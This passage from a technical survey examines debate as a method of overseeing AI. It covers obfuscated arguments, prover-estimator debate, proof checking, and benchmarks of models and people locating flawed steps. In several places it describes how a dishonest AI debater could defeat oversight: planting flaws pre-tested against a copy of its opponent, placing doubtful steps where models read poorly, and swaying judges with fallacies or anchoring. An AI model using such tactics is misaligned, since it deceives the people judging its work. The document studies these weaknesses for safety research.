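| The buyer paid and the first argument holds | 34 | 66 |
| The buyer paid, the first argument fails at its first step and the second holds | 35 | 65 |
| The buyer paid and both arguments fail at their last step | 67 | 33 |

In the running example, the graph has a possible objection to each of the 100 subclaims, and nobody knows which objection is sound. Each subclaim is relevant because the verdict on the main claim would depend on it if the other 99 were true. The judge therefore can't skip any of them at the start. If the judge checks 60 and finds them all true, the other 40 are still relevant. This agrees with Li and colleagues' bound on the number of checks.

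The judge can accept the argument only after ruling out all 100 objections, so ruling out each one is strongly relevant to accepting it. No particular objection is strongly relevant to rejecting the argument, because any one of the 100, if sound, would be enough.

Influence scores don't narrow the search either. An influence score measures how much the main claim's strength changes per small change in one subclaim's score. If the modeller draws the 100 doubts as attackers under DF-QuAD, each subclaim's influence score is about 0.37. With 100 supporters under quadratic energy, it is about one millionth. In both cases, the false subclaim has the same influence score as all the others.

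If the scores differ, the product rule gives the most influence to the step with the lowest score. This helps when low scores indicate error. But a dishonest debater could word a true step awkwardly so that it looks doubtful, and the influence scores would then direct the judge to that step instead of the false one.

### Proof checking

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely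 enough for a computer to check every step.

The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that a key intermediate claim in Walter's 1986 proof was false, and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom and the group theorists Lyons and Solomon proved a new theorem to fill the gap. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes this as an alternative route to the same result. Cook notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem itself is true, even though its published proof was wrong.

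This false step in an enormous argument had been in print for 40 years. Formalization could expose it because Lean requires a claim to be proved from definitions and earlier results before it can support anything else, whereas grounded semantics accepts a premise until someone attacks it. A false claim has no such proof, so the people or agents working on it get stuck there. Getting stuck doesn't prove that the claim is false, since they may have missed a proof, but it shows them where to look for an error.

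Argumentation theory has had a similar error on a smaller scale. Cramer and Friese report that an earlier paper co-written by Cramer claimed closure for its system, but that the proof of one lemma overlooked strict rules without premises. In an argument graph of that paper, the faulty lemma would have counted as acceptable until somebody objected, whereas a proof checker would have rejected the lemma's proof.

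In proof checking, the computer checks every step, which is practical because each check is mechanical and needs no human judgement. It can still take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the job needed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

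Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 include Lean code for 290 results, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a judge who heard only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily be misled. Formalization fixes the meaning of a word within the proof, so its meaning can shift only when people translate between the formal statement and ordinary language.

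### Which debates could use proof checking

Mathematical claims and claims that a program meets a precise specification are the most obvious candidates for checking by computer. In the debate over whether RSA-2048 is prime, a computer could check both the honest debater's Miller–Rabin calculation and the proof that the Miller–Rabin test is correct. The judge could then reject the dishonest argument without learning which of its steps is false.

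A computer can check only part of a physics argument. If the argument is about how an iceberg affects the water level, a computer can check whether the claimed change follows from the laws of buoyancy and the stated masses, but not whether the iceberg really contains an air bubble. Claims about what people want, or what a policy would do, depend even more on premises that nobody can prove.

Partial formalization can still save the judge a lot of work. Suppose 70 of the 100 steps in the running example are deductions that a computer can check, and 30 are claims about the world. If each step is equally likely to be the false one, there is a 70% chance that it is a deduction and the computer will catch it. If the deductions all pass, the remaining 30 claims are as hard to tell apart as before, but the judge needs at least 24 checks instead of 80 to be right 90% of the time.

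## Can debate rules make the debaters reveal how doubtful each step is?

Somebody has to supply the scores and attacks in an argument graph. When the judge doesn't understand the subject, only the debaters know enough to do this, and both want to win. Some debate protocols therefore reward or penalize debaters for the numbers they state, so that they do better by giving an honest estimate than a convenient one.

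### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need estimates, because one debater writes out all of the reasoning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but having lawyers check every draft during training would be too expensive. In the protocol, Alice writes out each step in a form that a person could judge. Bob points to one step, the judge checks it, and Alice wins if it is correct. The honest debater can always win with little more work than it takes to carry out the reasoning once, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

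Obfuscation fails here because Bob can predict the judge's verdict on each step in turn. This assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement. For a million-step argument, Alice must also write out every step and Bob must read them all.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a debate variant for steps on which human verdicts vary. Alice states a probability for each successive result, and Bob may stop the debate to dispute one. The judge then tests the disputed probability. If Bob never objects, Alice wins. Alice is therefore penalized for a bad probability only if Bob can tell which one is bad.

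### Paying for honest probabilities

A standard way to reward honesty is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which an expert expects to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the Brier score as the best-known example. In its simplest form, the penalty is (y − x)², where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false.

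Suppose an expert thinks a claim is 70% likely. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. If the penalty were the distance between x and y rather than its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the expert would do better by exaggerating.

A scoring rule needs a verdict on each claim it scores. In the running example, the judge would have to check all 100 steps to score them all, and would then no longer need the probabilities. The judge could score one step at random, but then a debater who lied about a single step would rarely lose points for it.

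### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, defends an answer and divides it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is, and Alice chooses which probability to test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol so that Bob never has to say where the flaw in Alice's argument is.

Alice begins by saying whether the main claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. A random draw then comes out "true" with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round has five steps:

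1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She divides the claim into q subclaims, which an agreed aggregator combines.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination using Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator computes whether the claim would hold. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result (1 or 0) minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
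5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and it becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge's verdict on the current claim replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's verdict counts most.

Bob is like a bookmaker who has to post odds on every subclaim, while Alice decides what to bet on and which side to take. The fourth step checks that his odds are consistent. If he says a claim is 60% likely but his numbers for its parts imply 100%, Alice can say "too low" and earn the difference on average.

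### One false step among 100

In the running example, Alice dishonestly asserts the main claim. Bob knows it is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. Alice then presents her 100 steps. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His estimates for the steps imply a probability of 0 for the main claim, which matches his first estimate, so the consistency check does not help Alice.

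She then picks a step, which Bob has given a 0.99 probability of being true. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. She doesn't know which step is false either, so she gains 99 times in 100 and loses once, and her average gain is zero. With q steps, the most she can gain by saying "too low" is 1/q. If she divides the chosen step into 100 more, Bob can put the chance that each of those is false at 0.01%, which makes her possible gain even smaller.

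Bob needs the joint distribution for this. If he treated the 100 doubts as independent, his numbers would imply a probability of 0.366 that the main claim holds. Alice could then say that his first estimate of 0 was too low and collect a share of the difference.

Bob wins without finding the false step. His numbers say truthfully how little either debater knows about where it is.

### What the theorems guarantee

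An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about its parts grow by at most a factor of ρ each time the debate divides a claim. Let z be the correct truth values of the subclaims, Z a random draw from Bob's joint distribution, and M the aggregator. Stability requires that P(M(Z) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε whenever P(Zᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i. This is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ. The last round has a weight of 1, and each earlier round has 1/ρ times the weight of the next. If the debate divides a claim d times, the opening draw has a weight of 1/ρ^(d+1).

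Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- Completeness: if an honest prover has a ρ-stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for any prover, some estimator can keep its average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that the estimator can reduce by computing more.

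To illustrate completeness, suppose Alice truthfully says that two thirds of a large set of papers support her claim, so ρ is 4, and the judge can check any single paper. The last round has a weight of 1, the round before it 1/4, and the opening draw 1/16. If Bob honestly gives the claim a probability of 1, Alice earns 1/16.

Suppose Bob says 0.6 instead, which reduces Alice's expected opening reward by 0.025. If he keeps his probabilities for the papers consistent with 0.6, stability requires him to understate at least one of them by 0.1 or more. Alice picks that paper and gains at least 0.1 when the judge confirms it. If he gives honest probabilities for the papers, they imply 1 rather than 0.6, and Alice earns a quarter of the 0.4 difference, also 0.1. In both cases, Bob loses more than the 0.025 he saves.

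With the same weights, the honest twin of the running example would lose this protection. Bob could falsely claim that exactly one of its 100 true steps is wrong. This would save him 0.0625 on the opening draw, and Alice could win back only 0.01 by challenging a step.

Soundness does not require stability. A suitable estimator keeps a dishonest prover's average reward low, however fragile and obfuscated its argument is. But an honest prover with only a fragile argument may receive no more reward than a dishonest one.

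The guarantees hold only on average over many questions. They also apply at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it. At this equilibrium, the prover gives wrong answers on fewer than 5% of questions if it lacks stable arguments on at most 1% and can't answer its own subclaims on at most another 1%. Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantees in their October 2026 protocol, where honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does.

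### The correction of July 2026

The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, considering only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stayed within ε of the truth given any results for the earlier subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this as an error in July 2026. The revised condition limits only each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its probability without regard to the others.

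The difference matters because an estimator can assign probabilities that make errors occur together. Suppose three papers support a claim, and the claim needs at least two of them to be right. Bob assigns a probability of 5% to each of the three ways in which exactly two papers could be wrong, and 85% to all three being right. Each paper then has a 90% probability of being right, so Alice can gain only 0.1 by challenging one. Yet under Bob's estimates, the majority fails 15% of the time.

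The old condition did not take estimates like these into account. If the first paper is wrong, Bob puts the chance that the second is also wrong at 50%, which is far from the truth. If his error on each paper had been at most 10%, regardless of the earlier results, the majority would have failed at most 2.8% of the time. An argument could therefore meet the old condition and still let Bob gain by lying.

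The preprint also required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank at every division. With marginal probabilities, an argument cannot meet that requirement if the failure of its subclaims could overturn its claim. If Bob makes a decisive set of subclaims fail together with probability ε, the claim also fails with probability ε, so the error does not shrink. The revised proofs let errors grow by a factor of ρ at each division and set the rewards to match.

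### The estimator's cost

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can produce good probabilities with a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · nd²/η²), where n is the length of the question and each part of the circuit may consult the prover. The exponential factor comes from the joint distribution, since q subclaims have 2^q combinations of truth values. The factor was 2^(2q) in the earlier version.

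Dividing a claim into fewer parts reduces this factor but takes more rounds. The table gives the formulas' values for the running example's honest twin, for which ρ equals the number of parts in each division.

| How Alice divides the 100 steps | Divisions | Reward for a correct answer | Factor 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 1 | 1/10,000 | About 10^90 |
| Ten groups of ten | 2 | 1/1,000 | About a billion |
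| Repeated halving | 7 | 1/256 | 64 |

Halving makes the estimator's task manageable, but a correct answer earns Alice only 1/256 of the most she can win in the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a reward difference of 1/n becomes noticeable after roughly n debates. By that estimate, the difference would become noticeable in training only after hundreds of debates, even for arguments with just 100 steps, so the protocol saves little when every step is essential.

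The proof shows that a small enough circuit can be a good estimator, but it doesn't give a way to build one. The procedure in the proof starts with arbitrary probabilities, looks for a test that Alice could use to distinguish them from the truth, and adjusts them until no such test works. Each adjustment requires knowing the truth, so nobody can run this procedure on a hard question. Training would have to find the circuit another way.

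### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In a comment, Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the mathematics but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether the problem threatens methods that break arguments into parts.

Jacob Pfau asked why. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case the result might still be news to most people. He also suggested that the proof that small estimators exist might be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that the problem had always been one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that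 look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post.

The running example supports this objection. Bob can defeat the dishonest argument, but at practical reward weights he can defeat the matching honest argument in the same way. Barnes correctly pointed out that the 2025 stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as one that needs every step to be correct. The corrected version admits such arguments if ρ is large enough, but only with the trade-off shown in the table.

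Irving largely agreed with the original comment. He wanted more debates with human participants, and datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes suggested that the debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving similarly propose making each basic judgement by a vote across several independent pieces of evidence. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this.

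Under the corrected condition, voting on each step also fails to make a conjunction stable, because a dishonest estimator can say that the votes for one unknown step all fail together. Independent evidence helps more if it bears directly on the conclusion, because the conclusion can then survive the loss of one line of argument.

Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

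The guarantees also depend on the two debaters having similar knowledge. Irving told another commenter that a much stronger prover could present arguments that the estimator could not defend against. Asked about judges with systematic biases, such as a tendency to believe cheerful claims, Irving called this a big issue. The last round treats the judge's verdict as the truth, so a biased judge would reward an estimator for predicting the bias.

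### An attempt to train the two roles

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama language models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) to play the prover and the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a given answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

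The main experiment ran for up to 100 training iterations. In each one, the models debated every claim in a batch three times, and the researchers then trained the estimator to lower its Brier score. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration to give the estimator time to adapt, in line with the theory. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

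Neither the estimator nor the prover learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. The larger models did no better, and training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests one reason. The subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 0.5, even though it had access to the passage. Comparing the probabilities of a claim and its subclaims is useful only if the subclaims determine whether the claim is true.

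Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models struggled with the basic task of dividing a claim sensibly, and much stronger models are now available. It does show that incentives that are good in theory may give a model too weak a signal to learn from. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues more generally that debate theory has ignored how a model learns the correct answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports more success with another form of debate training. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The paper leaves for future work tasks whose answers can't be evaluated automatically.

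Guan and Hou's experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because they kept the debates shallow and did not construct arguments with hidden flaws. Their method of training the estimator would not work for such arguments either, because it used verdicts on individual subclaims, which nobody can easily provide for an obfuscated argument. This is why the judge in the original protocol gives only one verdict per debate.

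### Scores with and without penalties

Gradual semantics and prover-estimator debate both assign numbers to the steps of an argument. If a debater gives a base score of 0.99 to a step that deserves 0.6, a gradual semantics such as DF-QuAD uses the 0.99 and doesn't penalize the debater. In prover-estimator debate, an opponent who suspects the error can bet against the number and be rewarded for it.

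Bob must also give more information under the protocol than DF-QuAD uses. Suppose a claim faces one objection, and the objection faces one reply. The claim fails only if the objection's premise is true and the reply's premise is false, and each premise has a 50% chance of being true. If the claim's base score is 1, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.75, which is the correct probability if the two premises are independent. If both premises depend on the same document and are true or false together, the claim is certain to hold, because the reply's premise is true whenever the objection's is. If exactly one premise must be true, the claim has a 50% chance of holding. Bob has to choose among these cases when he states his joint distribution, and Alice can bet against the probability it implies.

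The penalty works only against errors that Alice can detect. If both debaters wrongly think a step is almost certain, Bob can give it a high probability, and Alice will have no reason to challenge it.

### How the winning rule shapes the arguments

Argumentation theory usually doesn't explain why anyone would supply honest attacks. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes games in which players take turns adding arguments to a shared graph, and a player loses if they can't make the graph produce the verdict they want. These rules reward players for changing the verdict, whether or not their arguments are true.

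*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how a judge could choose a rule that favours the better-supported side. In its example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has tended to increase or decrease economic productivity. One economist can point to 32 supporting historical cases and the other to only 8, but the politician has time to check just four from each. Both economists can supply four genuine cases, so checking them doesn't show which side has more.

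The politician can instead announce in advance a preference for cases from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. More generally, the politician can rank all possible sets of four cases at random and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the wrong side wins about once in 515 debates.

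This rule changes what the economists say, because they now look for the cases that rank highest instead of the most informative ones. Debaters would similarly adapt their arguments if a semantics were announced as the rule for winning. For example, under the weakest link rule they could add any number of steps that are each 99% likely to be true without penalty, and under DF-QuAD they would gain by presenting claims that must all hold together as if each supported the conclusion separately.

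Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule always picks the right winner is NP-complete, though good approximate rules exist when one side has many more arguments available. Their method also requires that the judge can check whatever the debaters submit. The judge can't check an obfuscated argument, and a dishonest debater might be able to produce as many obfuscated arguments as an honest debater can produce sound ones.

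### Using the graph as the aggregator

Prover-estimator debate could be combined with argument graphs, though none of the works discussed here tests this proposal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the argument and counterargument structure of the original debate game, and they hope future work can combine such features. A graph could provide that structure, and a semantics could serve as the agreed aggregator.

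Alice would divide her claim by drawing a small graph of supporting arguments, objections and replies. Bob would state a joint distribution over which of the arguments' premises are true. After a random draw selected one combination of true and false premises, a program would remove the arguments with false premises and apply grounded semantics to determine whether the main claim stands. The rewards would work as before. In the example with one objection and one reply, if Bob gave the claim a probability of 0.5 but treated the two premises as independent, Alice could say "too low" and earn a share of the 0.25 difference.

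This would penalize wrong numbers in the graph and let Bob express connections between doubts, which he cannot do with separate base scores. It would also show the judge how the probability of the whole follows from the probabilities of the parts.

To serve as an aggregator, however, the graph would have to give the right answer whenever its premises have the right values. A graph that omits a sound objection can give the wrong answer even then, so Bob would need a way to add objections or show that Alice's graph is incomplete. The rules would also need to cover cases where grounded semantics leaves the claim undecided. If an undecided claim counted as rejected, Bob could try to win by adding objections that merely create ties.

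Size would be another problem. If Bob had to state a joint distribution for 30 premises at once, the factor 2^(3q) would be about 10^27, so the debaters would have to divide the graph into small pieces, each with only a few attacks or supports, and examine one piece at a time. If the graph represents 100 steps that must all hold, dividing it this way again produces the small rewards in the table.

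## How well do people and models find one wrong step?

Somebody still has to find the false step, whatever verdict a semantics computes. Researchers have tested language models and people on this task, and the best model now finds most of the known errors in a set of recent mathematics papers. But most of the errors in such tests are ones that somebody overlooked, and a second reader who looks in the right place will recognize them. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters have looked for the error and failed to find it.

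This difference is hard to avoid, because researchers can score an answer only if they know where the error is. Either somebody has already found it, which proves that it can be found, or the researchers planted it.

### Errors that authors later corrected

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, introduces MathErrataBench, a test made up of 200 mathematics preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of the issues come from corrections the preprints' authors made in later versions. A model reads the full source of a paper and lists the issues it finds, and a second model compares that list with the known issues.

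GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, while the next best of the 11 models found 54.1%. GPT-6 Astra also found 45 of the 47 serious issues, which matter most to a judge. The benchmark rates an issue as serious if repairing it would take an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or if no repair is known. However, GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers, and 72 issues, most of them minor, were missed by all 11 models. The average model found 53% of the broken proof steps but only 35% of the passages that claim more than the paper proves.

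These scores don't count false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, and the other models reported between two and seven. Astra found 555 known issues in 200 papers, or fewer than three per paper, so roughly 12 of its 15 reports per paper matched no known issue. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never corrected, but a judge would have to check them all.

A model's objections are useless to a judge if the model objects to nearly everything, whether or not it contains an error. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B claimed to find "clear errors" in almost all the published articles it read. GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of the articles from six of the eight journals.

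A vague objection can be almost as unhelpful. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests automatic reviewers on papers withdrawn because of an error. The best system identified the error in 26% of the papers, even when similar criticisms counted as matches. For one paper, withdrawn over a flaw in Lemma 9, the system wrote that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established". This objection points to the right part of the paper but doesn't identify the error, and a dishonest debater could make the same objection to any difficult lemma in a sound proof.

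### When many checks find nothing

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a checking tool running on the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

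If each of the twelve checks had an independent 30% chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it only about 1% of the time. Either each check's chance was much lower, or the checks missed the error for the same reason. Repeated checks by similar models are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent checks would be.

OSVerify found an error that the earlier checks had overlooked. Before then, the record of twelve clean checks would have looked the same whether the proof was sound or had an error that nobody could locate.

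*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) suggests where such blind spots come from. It tests models on 21 difficult proofs, ten of them invalid. A model that simply read each proof caught eight of the ten. The other two presented false claims in a rigorous and plausible form, and the claims came from areas of mathematics the model did not know well.

The paper's own method checks a proof step by step and accepts it only after verifying every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or if it resumes work five times in a row without progress. The second rule protects against obfuscated arguments, but it has the drawback that Barnes pointed out, since the method also rejects any sound proof it gets stuck on.

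### Errors that a model plants and its copy misses

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors into papers from a machine learning conference, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. They removed errors that the models themselves rated as too easy, then asked a fresh copy of the model that had planted each error to find it, and discarded the errors it found. GPT 5 missed 632 of 1,358 errors and Gemini missed 1,560 of 2,971, about half in each case.

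The final benchmark has 713 papers, each with one planted error. Models read the paper and returned up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. GPT 5 did best, with the error among its top ten passages in 39.1% of papers and among its top three in 19.2%. People examined 118 of the planted errors and confirmed 110 as valid scientific errors. Newer models would probably score higher.

Xi and colleagues' filtering matters more for debate than the scores do. Debaters typically train against copies of themselves, so a dishonest one could filter its arguments the same way. It could draft many flawed arguments, try each on a copy of its opponent, and use one whose flaw the copy misses. The honest debater's success rate on ordinary errors, such as those in MathErrataBench, would then overstate its chance of catching the selected flaw.

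These errors still differ from the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The copy had only one attempt, and Xi and colleagues note that repeating the filter would have removed a few more errors. The model that planted an error can also identify its location. Cross-examination might reveal that location, but it can't reveal one that neither debater can identify.

### Knowing that something is wrong and knowing where

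Some benchmarks measure the ability to detect an error separately from the ability to locate it. *FaithSieve* (2026) distinguishes binary accuracy, which is how often a system correctly tells valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones, from exact accuracy, which also requires the system to name the first wrong step in each invalid proof. A debater facing an obfuscated argument can tell that the argument is wrong but can't find the wrong step.

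*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how well people and models find a wrong step in records of AI agents at work. Like a long argument, an agent's record has many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. The benchmark has 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps in total, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run. Rahman and colleagues gave the records to six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

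| Type of task | Average steps per run | First mistake named exactly (best model) | F1 for spotting failed runs (best model) | F1 if a model calls every run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 28 | 26.8% | 69.9% | 68% |
| Computer use | 33 | 32.3% | 88.2% | 86% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 63.2% | 80.0% | 54% |

F1 combines the share of flagged runs that failed with the share of failed runs that the model flagged. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to know that a run went wrong than to know where. The last column, calculated from the number of failed runs in each group, weakens this conclusion. On the two groups of long runs, the best models scored only about two points higher than a model that calls every run a failure. Naming the exact step in 27% of software runs, however, is far better than guessing, which would succeed about 4% of the time.

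The models' answers were also often close to the wrong step. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% of the failed software runs and was within three steps of it in 48.7%. A judge who checked the step it chose and the three on either side would find the mistake about half the time.

The models did best on the shortest runs, but those runs also involved a different kind of task, so length may not be the only reason. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence about length, though for an older model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model's accuracy at detecting an error generally fell as the text got longer, and was lower when the error was in the middle than at the beginning or end. A dishonest debater could exploit such a weakness by choosing where to put the doubtful steps.

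How well models find a wrong step also depends on the kind of error. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had more trouble with corrupted steps that cite the right rule but give the wrong result than with those that cite a rule that doesn't apply. A model only has to compare the rule with the step to notice that the rule doesn't apply, but to notice a wrong result it has to carry out the step itself and compare the answers.

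Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on human labels of which steps were wrong. They report that it located first mistakes better than much larger general-purpose models, including in scientific tasks it had not seen in training. When they used Scout to choose among several attempts by an agent, the success rate on one set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Training can therefore improve the ability to locate errors, but this training needs labels, which nobody can provide for a naturally arising obfuscated argument.

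### What an imperfect error finder saves

Suppose a judge uses a model to search the running example's 100 steps for the one false step. The model wrongly flags each true step 5% of the time. We assume this rate because MathErrataBench doesn't measure it. The judge checks every flagged step and is always right about it. Before the search, the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be the flawed one or its honest twin.

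| Chance that the model flags the false step | Average steps the judge checks if the argument is flawed | Chance that the argument is flawed if the checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, as for serious issues in MathErrataBench | 6 | 4% |
| 77%, as for all issues in MathErrataBench | 6 | 19% |
| 5%, the same as for a true step | 5 | 49% |

With a model as good as the one in the top row, six checks expose the flaw 96% of the time, whereas the judge without a model needed about 90 checks to expose it 90% of the time. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' lower bound, which doesn't cover models that can predict human verdicts.

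The saving is smaller if the detection rate is 77% and the judge wants to expose the flaw 90% of the time. The judge would have to check the flagged steps and more than half of the unflagged ones, about 59 steps in total.

In the bottom row, neither debater can locate the flaw. The model flags the false step no more often than a true one, so the judge ends up almost as unsure as before.

Knowing which row applies is hard, but benchmark scores could help. If debaters reliably find planted flaws in arguments of a certain kind, their failure to find one in a new argument of that kind is good evidence that the argument is sound. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the ones a dishonest debater would choose, so a benchmark filtered like FLAWS would be a better guide than one built from authors' corrections.

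### Judges in debates

Even when a debater can locate a flaw, the judge has to recognize it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. In most debates, one side tried to sway the judge with logical fallacies, jargon, greater length, or anchoring, which means creating an early impression that later evidence has to overcome.

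The devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues had kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other.

In the fallacy condition, the researchers planted bad reasoning, such as false dilemmas and arguments that assume their own conclusion. This shifted verdicts by 7.1 points, but the interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so the effect could be due to chance. Across all the devices, 30% of participants correctly said which side was using one, and 11% could say which device it was.

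The planted fallacies were overlooked flaws, since anyone familiar with the list of fallacies could find them. The opponent could not point them out, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's replies unchanged. The experiment therefore tested whether judges notice a fallacy unaided, but not how much an opponent's objection would help.

Speaking order had a larger effect than the devices. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. An argument graph has no speaking order, so it might reduce this effect, although people would still read its nodes in some order.

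*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

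Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, far below the 99% certainty that judges in the physics debates often needed to side with the honest debater.

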